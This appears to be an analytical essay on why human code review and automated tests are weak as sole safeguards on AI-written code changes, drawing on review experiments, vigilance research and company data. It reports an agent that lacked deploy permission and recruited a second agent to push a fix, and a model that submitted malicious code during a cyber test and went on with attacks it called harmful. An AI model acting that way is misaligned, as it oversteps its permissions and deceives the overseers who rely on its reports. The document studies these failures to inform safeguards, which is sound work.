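# Human review and automated tests as sole safeguards on AI code changes: why each is weak and how their failures combine

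## How an AI-written change is approved, and what full containment would require

Software teams usually decide whether to accept a code change through code review and automated testing. In a review, someone other than the author reads the change before it is accepted. In automated testing, programs run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Both practices developed when humans wrote the code. The software engineer Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace because an experienced programmer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. This is no longer true when AI agents write the code. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code.

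Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, took both figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of edits, or disclose how much of the code went into use without human retouching. The 90% figure is therefore a good measure of who writes the code, but not of how much code no person has read. Most firms probably have a lower share, since Anthropic describes itself as one of the heaviest users of its own technology. But the shift extends beyond Anthropic, and more than one review in five on GitHub now involves an agent, according to figures that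 Osmani collected.

### The path of one change

Suppose an engineer at a subscription business asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers download their old invoices. The agent works on its own copy of the code. It reads the billing files, writes the new function, perhaps adds some tests, and submits the edit for approval. Programmers call a proposed edit a pull request, or a change, and they merge it when they accept it into the shared code. A check is any step that can stop a change before it takes effect.

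*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the company arranges these steps. Before the agent submits a change, standing instruction files list insecure patterns for it to avoid, and a security review runs while it writes. The agent works on a remote machine that can reach only a short list of internet destinations.

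Submitting the change runs the test suite, the automated tests for that code. For the invoice function, one test might create a customer with three invoices, request a download and confirm that three come back. Another might log in as one customer, request a different customer's invoice and confirm that the request is refused. Anthropic runs a round of tests on rules of this kind, such as the rule that one user can never read another's data, and those tests trigger extra manual review. But the tests cover only rules that somebody thought of. If the suite contains only the first test, a function that lets any customer download anyone's invoices will pass.

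An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it. At Anthropic, several AI reviewers read each change, and each covers a narrow subject and has access to information about past incidents. A comment alone doesn't block a change. When a reviewer's verdict decides whether the change goes in, the reviewer is acting as a classifier, an automated system that labels changes acceptable or suspect. Before Clinton's team lets new AI reviewers decide whether changes go in, the reviewers post comments for humans to approve, and the team tests them with deliberately malicious changes.

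Human approval used to be the constant step in this process, and it has changed the most. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for every change in some codebases. In others, AI reviewers can approve a change, the system logs the reasons, and people read a sample of the approvals, weighted towards risky code. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its changes. Osmani also recommends matching review to risk. In his scheme, a configuration edit gets a simple automated style check and a quick look, while code that handles payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a human who owns that system.

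Other changes skip human review even though nobody decided they should. Faros AI, which sells products in this market, followed 22,000 developers and found that merges with no review rose 31.3% as teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up with the volume.

After the merge, Anthropic runs the software in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, where scanners probe it and, for major launches, outside testers attack it. Anthropic then releases the invoice button to customers. Monitoring continues after release and can cut short the harm from a bad change, but it is not a check in the sense above, because the change has already taken effect. A sampled approval that a person first reads a week after release is not a check either, for the same reason.

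An alarm in Anthropic's live system can also start a change. An agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, which it has no permission to deploy. After one model upgrade, this agent asked a second agent that could write code to push the fix through. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives the agent.

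### Mistakes and unwanted aims

A change can be bad by mistake or on purpose, and a check that is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding the other. When the author makes an honest mistake, the code doesn't do what they intended. The agent that didn't verify who was requesting the invoice was trying to write a correct download function, but wrote one that could give invoices to the wrong people.

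The other possibility is an edit that serves an aim nobody asked for. The code may work exactly as its author intended, but the people who set the task would have rejected it had they understood it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered such a case in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test. No real-world harm resulted (AISI, October 2026).

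Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, which had been told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, took actions outside that scope in 9 of 43 runs. That rate does not carry over to ordinary programming, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. An unwanted aim can also come from outside the model. Clinton's list of threats includes an agent that picks up hostile instructions from material it reads and then introduces a malicious change on a stranger's behalf.

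Teams have long records of mistakes, and Osmani regards the weaknesses of AI-written code as known and easy enough to locate that a review process can look for them. Teams have far fewer records of unwanted aims, and how well a check catches ordinary bugs is weak evidence of how well it would catch those aims.

Explanations from the author also lose value when the author is an AI. Osmani wants agents to attach a log of what they were trying to do and which options they ruled out, since a reviewer otherwise has to infer the code's purpose from the code itself. This is sensible advice for catching mistakes, but it is less useful against unwanted aims, because an agent's account of its work may be accurate and still not indicate what the agent will do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. The model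 frequently went ahead with an attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Tests on models from other developers gave similar results.

### Quality control and full containment

A team can hold the approval path to one of two standards. Under quality control, the team aims for few defects on average, accepts that some will get through, and weighs the work of repairing them against the harm from delay. Under full containment, the team claims that no seriously harmful change can take effect.

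Clinton reports good results in quality control. The share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. At Intercom, deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. He also estimates that Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is a real gain, since every one of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time. For containment, though, the other two thirds matter, because the new reviews would have missed them too.

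AISI's own standard is much closer to containment, because it requires test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI did not meet that standard in the July incident. A human maintainer of the software project read the malicious code and refused it, which counts in favour of human review. But AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance where there should have been a technical barrier. A check in that position is a sole safeguard, so if it fails, nothing else prevents the harm.

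Because full containment is defined by what changes can do, a clean record is not enough to establish it. Suppose 10,000 changes have been merged and none has done serious harm. The true rate of harmful changes might still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of 10,000 harmless changes in a row is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. A team that merges 10,000 changes a month would then expect three harmful ones in the next month. This estimate also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and a new model or attacker can suddenly make that assumption false. To establish containment, a team would need to show either that every kind of harmful change must fail a check or that merged code cannot do serious harm whatever it contains.

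### Counting what gets through

A check's miss rate is the share of bad changes it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good changes it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because it could miss nothing by flagging every change or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. Osmani cites a benchmark in which the AI reviewer Greptile caught 82% of bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit caught 44%, so their miss rates were 18% and 56%, but Greptile raised more false alarms.

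Published scores often don't measure how many problems a reviewer misses. Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of their AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure covers only the problems it reported. A reviewer that made one correct objection and missed every other problem would score perfectly.

The basic sum needs three numbers. If *N* is the number of changes, *d* the share with a serious defect and *m* the miss rate, then the number of bad changes that get through is

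*N* × *d* × *m*.

If 2% of 10,000 monthly changes carry a serious defect, 200 changes are bad. A check with a 10% miss rate lets 20 of them through, and one with a 1% miss rate lets 2 through. If the volume doubles, those figures become 40 and 4, even though the checks are as good as before. False alarms also double, so a check with a 5% false alarm rate goes from flagging 490 good changes a month to flagging 980, and somebody or something has to clear each one.

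The 2% is only an illustration, but the growth in volume is realistic. If the number of changes rose 45-fold, as daily code per engineer has at Anthropic, the check with the 10% miss rate would let through 900 bad changes a month. To get back to 20, the team would need a miss rate of about 0.2%. The number of changes has probably grown less than the amount of code, because AI-era changes are also larger, by 51% on average in the Faros data.

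The share of changes with serious defects may also rise. CodeRabbit, which sells the code review tool of that name, compared 320 open-source changes co-authored by AI with 150 written by humans alone and found about 1.7 times as many issues per change in the AI group. If serious defects followed the same ratio, the 2% would become 3.4%, and 34 bad changes would get through instead of 20.

### The argument against relying on the checks

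The case that these checks cannot provide full containment has four premises, the last of which follows from the others.

1. Every check misses some kinds of change.
2. The misses of different checks overlap.
3. Where volume is high or harm is irreversible, even a small joint miss rate matters, that is, a small share of bad changes that every check lets through.
4. Passing the checks therefore does not establish full containment.

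The word "kinds" matters in the first premise because repeating a check won't catch the kinds of bad changes it misses. A test suite with no test for access to other people's invoices will pass the leaky function every time it runs. If a check instead missed a random tenth of bad changes on each run, a team could run it twice and miss only a hundredth of them.

The second premise is the best one for a defender of the checks to dispute. If every kind of harmful change had at least one check that always caught it, the gaps in the other checks would not matter. Clinton comes close to claiming this when he writes that narrow review agents with separate contexts do not share biases and blind spots. Osmani expects the opposite, that models that write, review and judge one another's code have broadly correlated blind spots, especially when they belong to the same family. Clinton's own account of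 the release stage partly supports Osmani. He reports that fewer vulnerabilities get that far than before, but that those that do are among the subtlest and hardest to catch. Each check removes the easy cases and leaves a harder set for the next, so a check's score on ordinary bugs will overstate how well it performs when it comes last.

On the third premise, if the joint miss rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of ten seriously harmful changes takes effect is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. For a hundred such changes, it is about 63%. Both figures assume that misses are independent of each other. Whether 10% is tolerable depends on whether reversing the change would undo the harm. Reversal is enough if the invoice function prints the wrong date, but it can't recover the records if the function has sent every customer's data to strangers.

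Most software needs nothing like full containment. Osmani bases the amount of checking on what happens when the code breaks, and he is right that a developer whose project has no users can leave nearly all the review to machines. For payment systems and personal data, he would keep a human reviewing the critical paths and never let AI agents approve one another's work unattended.

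## What a careful human reviewer finds and misses

Osmani's advice for payment systems depends on a person reading the critical code before it goes live. Tired or hurried reviewers miss more than fresh ones, but reviewers who have time and take the task seriously also miss many serious flaws, for reasons that have little to do with tiredness.

### What the reading involves

A review tool usually shows a change as a list of files, with deleted lines in red and added lines in green. The reviewer has to work out from these lines what the author was trying to do before judging whether the code does it. Other parts of the program may rely on what the old lines did, so the reviewer also has to think about code the tool isn't showing. And they have to imagine inputs the author overlooked, such as an empty list or a negative number.

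Suppose the subscription business from the earlier example wants its invoice page to display "Nothing overdue" instead of "£0.00". An agent submits a change that adds two lines, marked here with plus signs:

```
 def overdue_total(customer):
     invoices = overdue_invoices(customer)
+    if not invoices:
+        return None
     return sum(i.amount for i in invoices)
```

`None` is the Python language's value for "nothing here", and the agent also edits the invoice page so that it displays the new message whenever it receives `None`. Each line does what it should, and the page works. But a file outside the change contains a job that runs every night:

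```
if overdue_total(customer) != 0:
    suspend(customer)
```

Before the change, a customer with nothing overdue had a total of 0, and the job did not suspend them. Now their total is `None`, which is not equal to 0 in Python, so the job raises no error and suspends every customer who has paid on time.

A reviewer could catch this by asking what else uses `overdue_total`. A search will find the nightly job in seconds if it is in the same codebase, but may find nothing if the job belongs to another team and fetches the total over a network. The reviewer also has to keep the old behaviour, the new behaviour and the job's assumption in mind at once. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding defects spread over several places. Working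 memory was only weakly linked to finding other kinds of defect.

### Experiments with planted flaws

A real project's records can't show how many flaws its reviewers missed, because some may still be undiscovered. Experimenters get around this by planting a known flaw in a change and counting how many people report it. Three such experiments used short, human-written Java changes, and most of their participants were working developers.

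In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code didn't check what users typed in. In the version that 80 participants read, this allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. In the version that the other 66 read, users could profit by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

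In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two flaws in code that registers users on a website. One copied private data into a log file whenever a database error occurred. The other scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave some of the 150 participants no special instructions and told others that they were interested in security problems.

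Fregnan and colleagues gave 106 participants a five-file change with ordinary bugs in two of the files. One faulty file came first and the other last, and the order varied between participants. One bug denied a discount to customers at one membership level, although a comment directly above the code stated the correct rule. The other overcharged for shipping to the UK.

| Experiment | Planted flaw | Condition | Found it | Miss rate |
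|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | ordinary review | 52 of 80 | 35% |
| | negative number accepted | ordinary review | 14 of 66 | 79% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | private data in log | ordinary review | 1 of 33 | 97% |
| | private data in log | told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 54% |
| | outdated password method | ordinary review | 7 of 33 | 79% |
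| | outdated password method | told to look for security problems | 25 of 41 | 39% |
| Fregnan and colleagues, 2022 | wrong discount | file shown first | 34 of 56 | 39% |
| | wrong discount | file shown last | 18 of 50 | 64% |
| | wrong shipping cost | file shown first | 26 of 50 | 48% |
| | wrong shipping cost | file shown last | 24 of 56 | 57% |

All three teams excluded people who had visibly made little effort, so these misses come from reviewers who were trying.

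The two flaws in the 2021 experiment had the same root cause, and reviewers could have spotted either one from the visible lines alone. Yet 65% of participants found the SQL injection and only 21% found the flaw involving a negative number. Those who caught the injection mostly said it was a common flaw or they had seen it before. Reviewers can learn about SQL injection from textbooks, but they have to work out for themselves how an attacker could use a negative number. Code changes that serve an aim nobody asked for are likely to be more like the negative-number flaw, since reviewers have few known examples to compare them with.

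Many reviewers also miss security flaws because they are looking for something else. In the 2022 experiment, asking reviewers to look for security problems raised detection of the log flaw from 3% to 46% and of the password flaw from 21% to 61%. Participants who weren't asked often explained that they had concentrated on other aspects of the code, and a few thought that security was somebody else's job. A team can reduce this problem with little effort by asking reviewers to check for security flaws. But each participant did only one review, so the experiment can't show whether the request would still work after a reviewer had seen it on a hundred changes.

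Adding a checklist to the request had no measurable benefit. One group got a list of 22 security questions, and another got seven questions that the researchers had tailored to this change and its planted flaws. Of the 41 people who used the tailored list, 22 still missed the private data in the log. The same number missed it in the group of 41 who had only the request.

Braz and colleagues gave reviewers an even stronger hint in 2021. After the first reading, they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number found it. Working reviewers never know for certain that a flaw is there. Even after being told, 45 of the 66 people never found the negative number, and some of them mistook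 an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Expertise probably matters a great deal. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers tried the task and spotted both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their success suggests that many of the other reviewers lacked knowledge a specialist would have. A team can send a change to a specialist only if it knows which speciality the change needs. In the example of the suspended customers, the useful expert would be whoever maintains the nightly job, and nothing in the change identifies that person.

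The order of the files also affected detection. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. The discount bug was found by 61% of reviewers when its file came first and 36% when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, which compares the ratios of finders to non-finders (34 to 22 and 18 to 32) and doesn't mean that reviewers were 64% less likely to find the bug. The shipping bug showed a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance. On average, reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet about three quarters of participants thought position had not affected them. Exhaustion is an unlikely explanation, since each file was only about 50 lines long.

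People who found one of these bugs were no more likely to find the other. Twenty-six people found both and 30 found neither, roughly what chance would produce. A sharp comment on one file is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer would have noticed a problem in another.

In real projects, the effect of position seems to be much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes to open-source software and checked which files later needed a bug fix. Of the files in first place, 56.7% needed one, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place. A later fix doesn't prove that the bug was already there during review, and files in different positions may differ in other ways. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because complicated files attract both comments and bugs. A rise in the share of changes that receive comments,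 like the one Clinton reports at Anthropic, is therefore weak evidence that fewer bugs are getting through.

I would not use any of these experimental rates to forecast how well a particular company's reviewers will do. The participants didn't know the codebase, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. A maintainer with years of experience of the same system would probably do better. But the changes were also short and self-contained, which made them easier to review than a change that breaks something in a file nobody opened.

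The lowest miss rate in the table is 35%, and a reviewer who is the only safeguard against serious harm would need one close to zero, so the exact rate doesn't matter for containment.

### What reviews are for

Most code review comments are not about bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 75% of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to maintain but didn't stop it from working. Research that Braz and colleagues cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were about security.

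These shares are not miss rates, since a project with few security flaws would also have few comments about them. A study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, comes closer to measuring one. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, the study found that 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. That figure is still a share of reviews, though, and calculating a miss rate would require a count of all the bad changes, including those that reviewers stopped.

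Defenders of code review can argue that finding bugs was never its main purpose. Studies at Microsoft and Google, which Fregnan and colleagues cite, found that review spreads knowledge through a team and gives its members a sense of shared ownership of the code. This is a fair defence of the practice, but it strengthens the case against relying on review alone, because a team that values review for spreading knowledge has no reason to expect it to stop every harmful change. The reviewer of the invoice change could suggest a clearer function name, learn how the business calculates overdue totals, and still approve code that suspends paying customers.

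The other benefits of review don't depend on catching every bug. Readable code is easier to repair when something goes wrong. Spreading knowledge may matter more when an agent wrote the code, because the reviewer may be the only person on the team who has read it.

### When no person wrote the code

Careless programmers often leave traces, such as inconsistent names or a comment that contradicts the code beneath it, and a reviewer who notices them will read the rest more suspiciously. But a language model can produce tidy code even when its logic is wrong. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) explains that models generate a likely continuation of the text so far, so their faulty code tends to look plausible. He argues that when a person makes a mistake, a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot it.

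Spinellis also argues that AI removes a safeguard, the need to understand unfamiliar code before changing it. Programmers working without AI usually fail if they lack that understanding. But a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices. The argument is reasonable, but the research did not test people on reviewing code.

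In New Relic's *State of AI Coding 2026* (2026), 94% of technology leaders rated AI-written code above human-written code at the time of review, which fits the idea that AI-written code makes a good first impression. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it has an interest in contrasting these ratings with how the code later performs. The ratings also don't measure whether the code was correct.

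A human author can usually explain why they chose one approach over another, and will often be around to fix the code later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about changes that came largely from AI. Most would not reject a change just because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would take responsibility after the merge. Where these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them, and the paper calls this extra work "reviewability debt". An agent can supply a rationale on request, but the replays of the July incident showed that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions.

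Reviewers may look longer at code they believe an AI wrote without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex. But the jumps between the points where their eyes rested stayed about the same length, and shorter jumps are a sign of closer reading. The researchers did not measure how many bugs participants found. The extra time may have helped, since an earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

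*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) used the opposite deception. Language models had written every patch, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written the one they selected, to measure prejudice against AI. Both designs separate beliefs about the author from the quality of the code. Neither measures what share of the flaws in AI-written code a team's reviewers would miss.

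Production data cover many more changes, but as usual, nobody knows the total number of flaws. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google, 2026) covers 3.52 million changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026 and compares AI-generated with human-written changes in C++. The AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are objections the author has to resolve before the change can go in, and 1.39 times as many comments overall.

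These ratios are not adjusted for the size of the change, so they don't show that AI-written code is worse line for line. The median AI-generated change touched 89 lines, against 33 for the median human one, and a larger change gives reviewers more to object to. Automated scans found correctness and safety problems per line of AI-generated code at 0.94 times the human rate. Programmers also withdrew AI-generated changes after merging them at about 0.9 times the human rate.

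Tran and colleagues take the low revert rate as a sign that reviewers and automated checks catch fatal errors in time. They may be right, and the low revert rate is the best evidence here for the existing checks. But people revert a change only when they notice the damage and trace it back to that change, and inefficiency is easy to overlook. Relative to their starting levels, functions written mostly by AI were using about 5% more computing power and 8% more memory than human-written functions by the end of the year. The researchers expected the survival of inefficient AI-written code to depend on how long the review took or how many rounds it went through, but they found no clear correlation with either.

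## What happens to review when changes arrive faster than people can read them

In the experiments with planted flaws, each participant reviewed a single change and had nothing else waiting. Reviewers at work have a queue, and a long one could lower detection in three ways. Reviewers may be overloaded, with too little time for each change. They may show a vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer a person keeps watch, even if the work comes no faster. They may also be subject to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare, even with unlimited time to look. A team can relieve overload with more reviewers or fewer changes, and a vigilance decrement with breaks, but these remedies don't address the low-prevalence effect because bad changes remain just as rare.

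### The time budget

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that the median respondent at one large software company spent six to ten hours a week on review. A reviewer with eight hours a week can spend 20 minutes on each change if 24 arrive, but only 10 minutes if 48 arrive.

Changes have also been getting larger. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. With that growth included, the reviewer's time per line falls from 34 seconds to about 10. That pace isn't reckless, since participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues spent about that long per line on the first file, but many of them still missed its bug.

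If the reviewer still spends 20 minutes on each change, 24 of the 48 weekly changes will be left over. After ten weeks, 240 will be waiting, which is another ten weeks of work. Sooner or later the team has to find more reviewers, read each change less closely, or merge some changes that nobody has read.

Reviewing a change takes time even if the team rejects it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for changes that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers rarely merged these changes and typically closed them within three days. Only 76 projects had marked any changes this way, and two of them accounted for 42% of the total. Other projects may receive similar changes without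 labelling them.

### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines from the air missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly.

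Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in performance during a long watch, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about what changes during the watch. People may become worse at telling signals from background, want stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking for a while.

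These results may not carry over to reading code, so it would be a mistake to assume that a reviewer loses 10% of their accuracy after half an hour. The signals in Mackworth's test were brief, while a code change stays on the screen until the reviewer acts. The complexity of the task also affects the decline, in a way that researchers haven't fully explained. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once. Their performance barely declined over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline was steeper than usual.

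Research on rare targets is closer to code review, because the searcher usually decides when to move on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner started this research in 2005 with an experiment that varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

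Expert searchers show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. A special session may also make people more alert, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

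How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Code reviewers find something to object to fairly often, but a reviewer might go years without seeing a change that secretly sends customer records to a stranger. If the same pattern holds for code, that reviewer would be especially likely to miss such a change.

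Sound reasoning can lead people to miss rare targets, such as bad code changes. Suppose a certain odd-looking line turns up nine times as often in bad changes as in good ones. If half of all changes are bad, a change containing that line is 90% likely to be bad. If only 1 in 100 is bad, the line raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. A reviewer who ignores the line will then be right 11 times out of 12 and approve a bad change the other time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people whose targets appeared in either 10% or 50% of searches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets have had little success.

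*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists tasks in which researchers have found the effect, including searches for road hazards, baggage scans and images of skin lesions, but it does not list code review. The planted-flaw experiments don't fill this gap, because someone who reviews one change can't learn how rare flaws are or tire over a long session. Low prevalence and tiredness are both good reasons to suspect that reviewers catch fewer flaws in a long queue of mostly sound changes, but neither gives a team a miss rate for its own reviewers. The evidence for overload is much more direct.

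### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

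The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the target was set. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

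Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to the company's changes. For every 100 changes it had handled before, it was now handling 310:

| What people did with the change | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

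Some of those silent approvals probably came from people who hadn't really examined the change. Others may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made. The company's records don't show which of these happened. Requiring human approval for every change wouldn't show it either, because reviewers satisfy that rule whether they spend 20 minutes on a change or 20 seconds.

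Overall waiting times could also have misled a manager about the speed of human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that got a human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the equivalent figure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more changes were skipping human review, not because review had become faster.

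Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, changes with the AI label were as likely as unlabelled ones to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The extra comments and time are some evidence of care, though the labelled changes may also have been harder tasks.

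*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds something similar in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A team's average review rate can therefore be high even when the code from its most prolific contributors is reviewed least.

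The company He and colleagues studied is not typical. It set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new codebases, where the gains in output were largest. Other companies' volume of changes may not triple so quickly. But any team whose volume of changes grows faster than its number of reviewers will also have to choose what to leave unread.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at their large multinational company and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. The survey asked how often reviewers had certain problems and whether those problems had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI.

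| Problem | At least half the time | More common than before | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
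| The same kinds of mistake appeared in several changes | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

In a separate question, 56% of respondents agreed that review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed. Reviewers also felt more pressure to work quickly. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many people "just rubber stamp" changes.

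The last three rows of the table show the opposite trend. Descriptions have improved, perhaps because a language model can write one in seconds, and reviewers see fewer repeated mistakes. Some other expected problems did not clearly worsen. Missing evidence of testing had become more common according to 34% of respondents and less common according to another 34%. Respondents reported no significant rise in changes merged without a review they had wanted to give. Among people who had used AI for reviewing, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. However, people who used it were no less likely than others to struggle with the volume of changes.

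These findings are all self-reported, and only 9% of the people contacted gave usable answers. Those struggling most with review may have been more likely to respond, or too busy to. The comparisons with the past also rely on memory, and each comes from around 240 to 320 people. Wanting to be more thorough doesn't show that a reviewer missed a bug. Still, the results are consistent with the activity logs that He and colleagues analysed at a different company, where changes also grew and human comments became less common, so faulty memory is less likely to explain both.

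The interviews were more negative than the survey. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of code authors who passed review comments straight to an AI agent, while survey respondents said repeated mistakes had become less common. Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees because they had the heaviest review loads, so the burden may fall mainly on a minority of reviewers. That minority matters more than its size suggests because each member reviews so many changes.

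### What a revert rate can show

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken the way people view mail in about 99% of cases. The team realised this only after merging the fix. Programmers usually revert such changes, so if overloaded reviewers are letting many more bad changes through, reverts should become more common.

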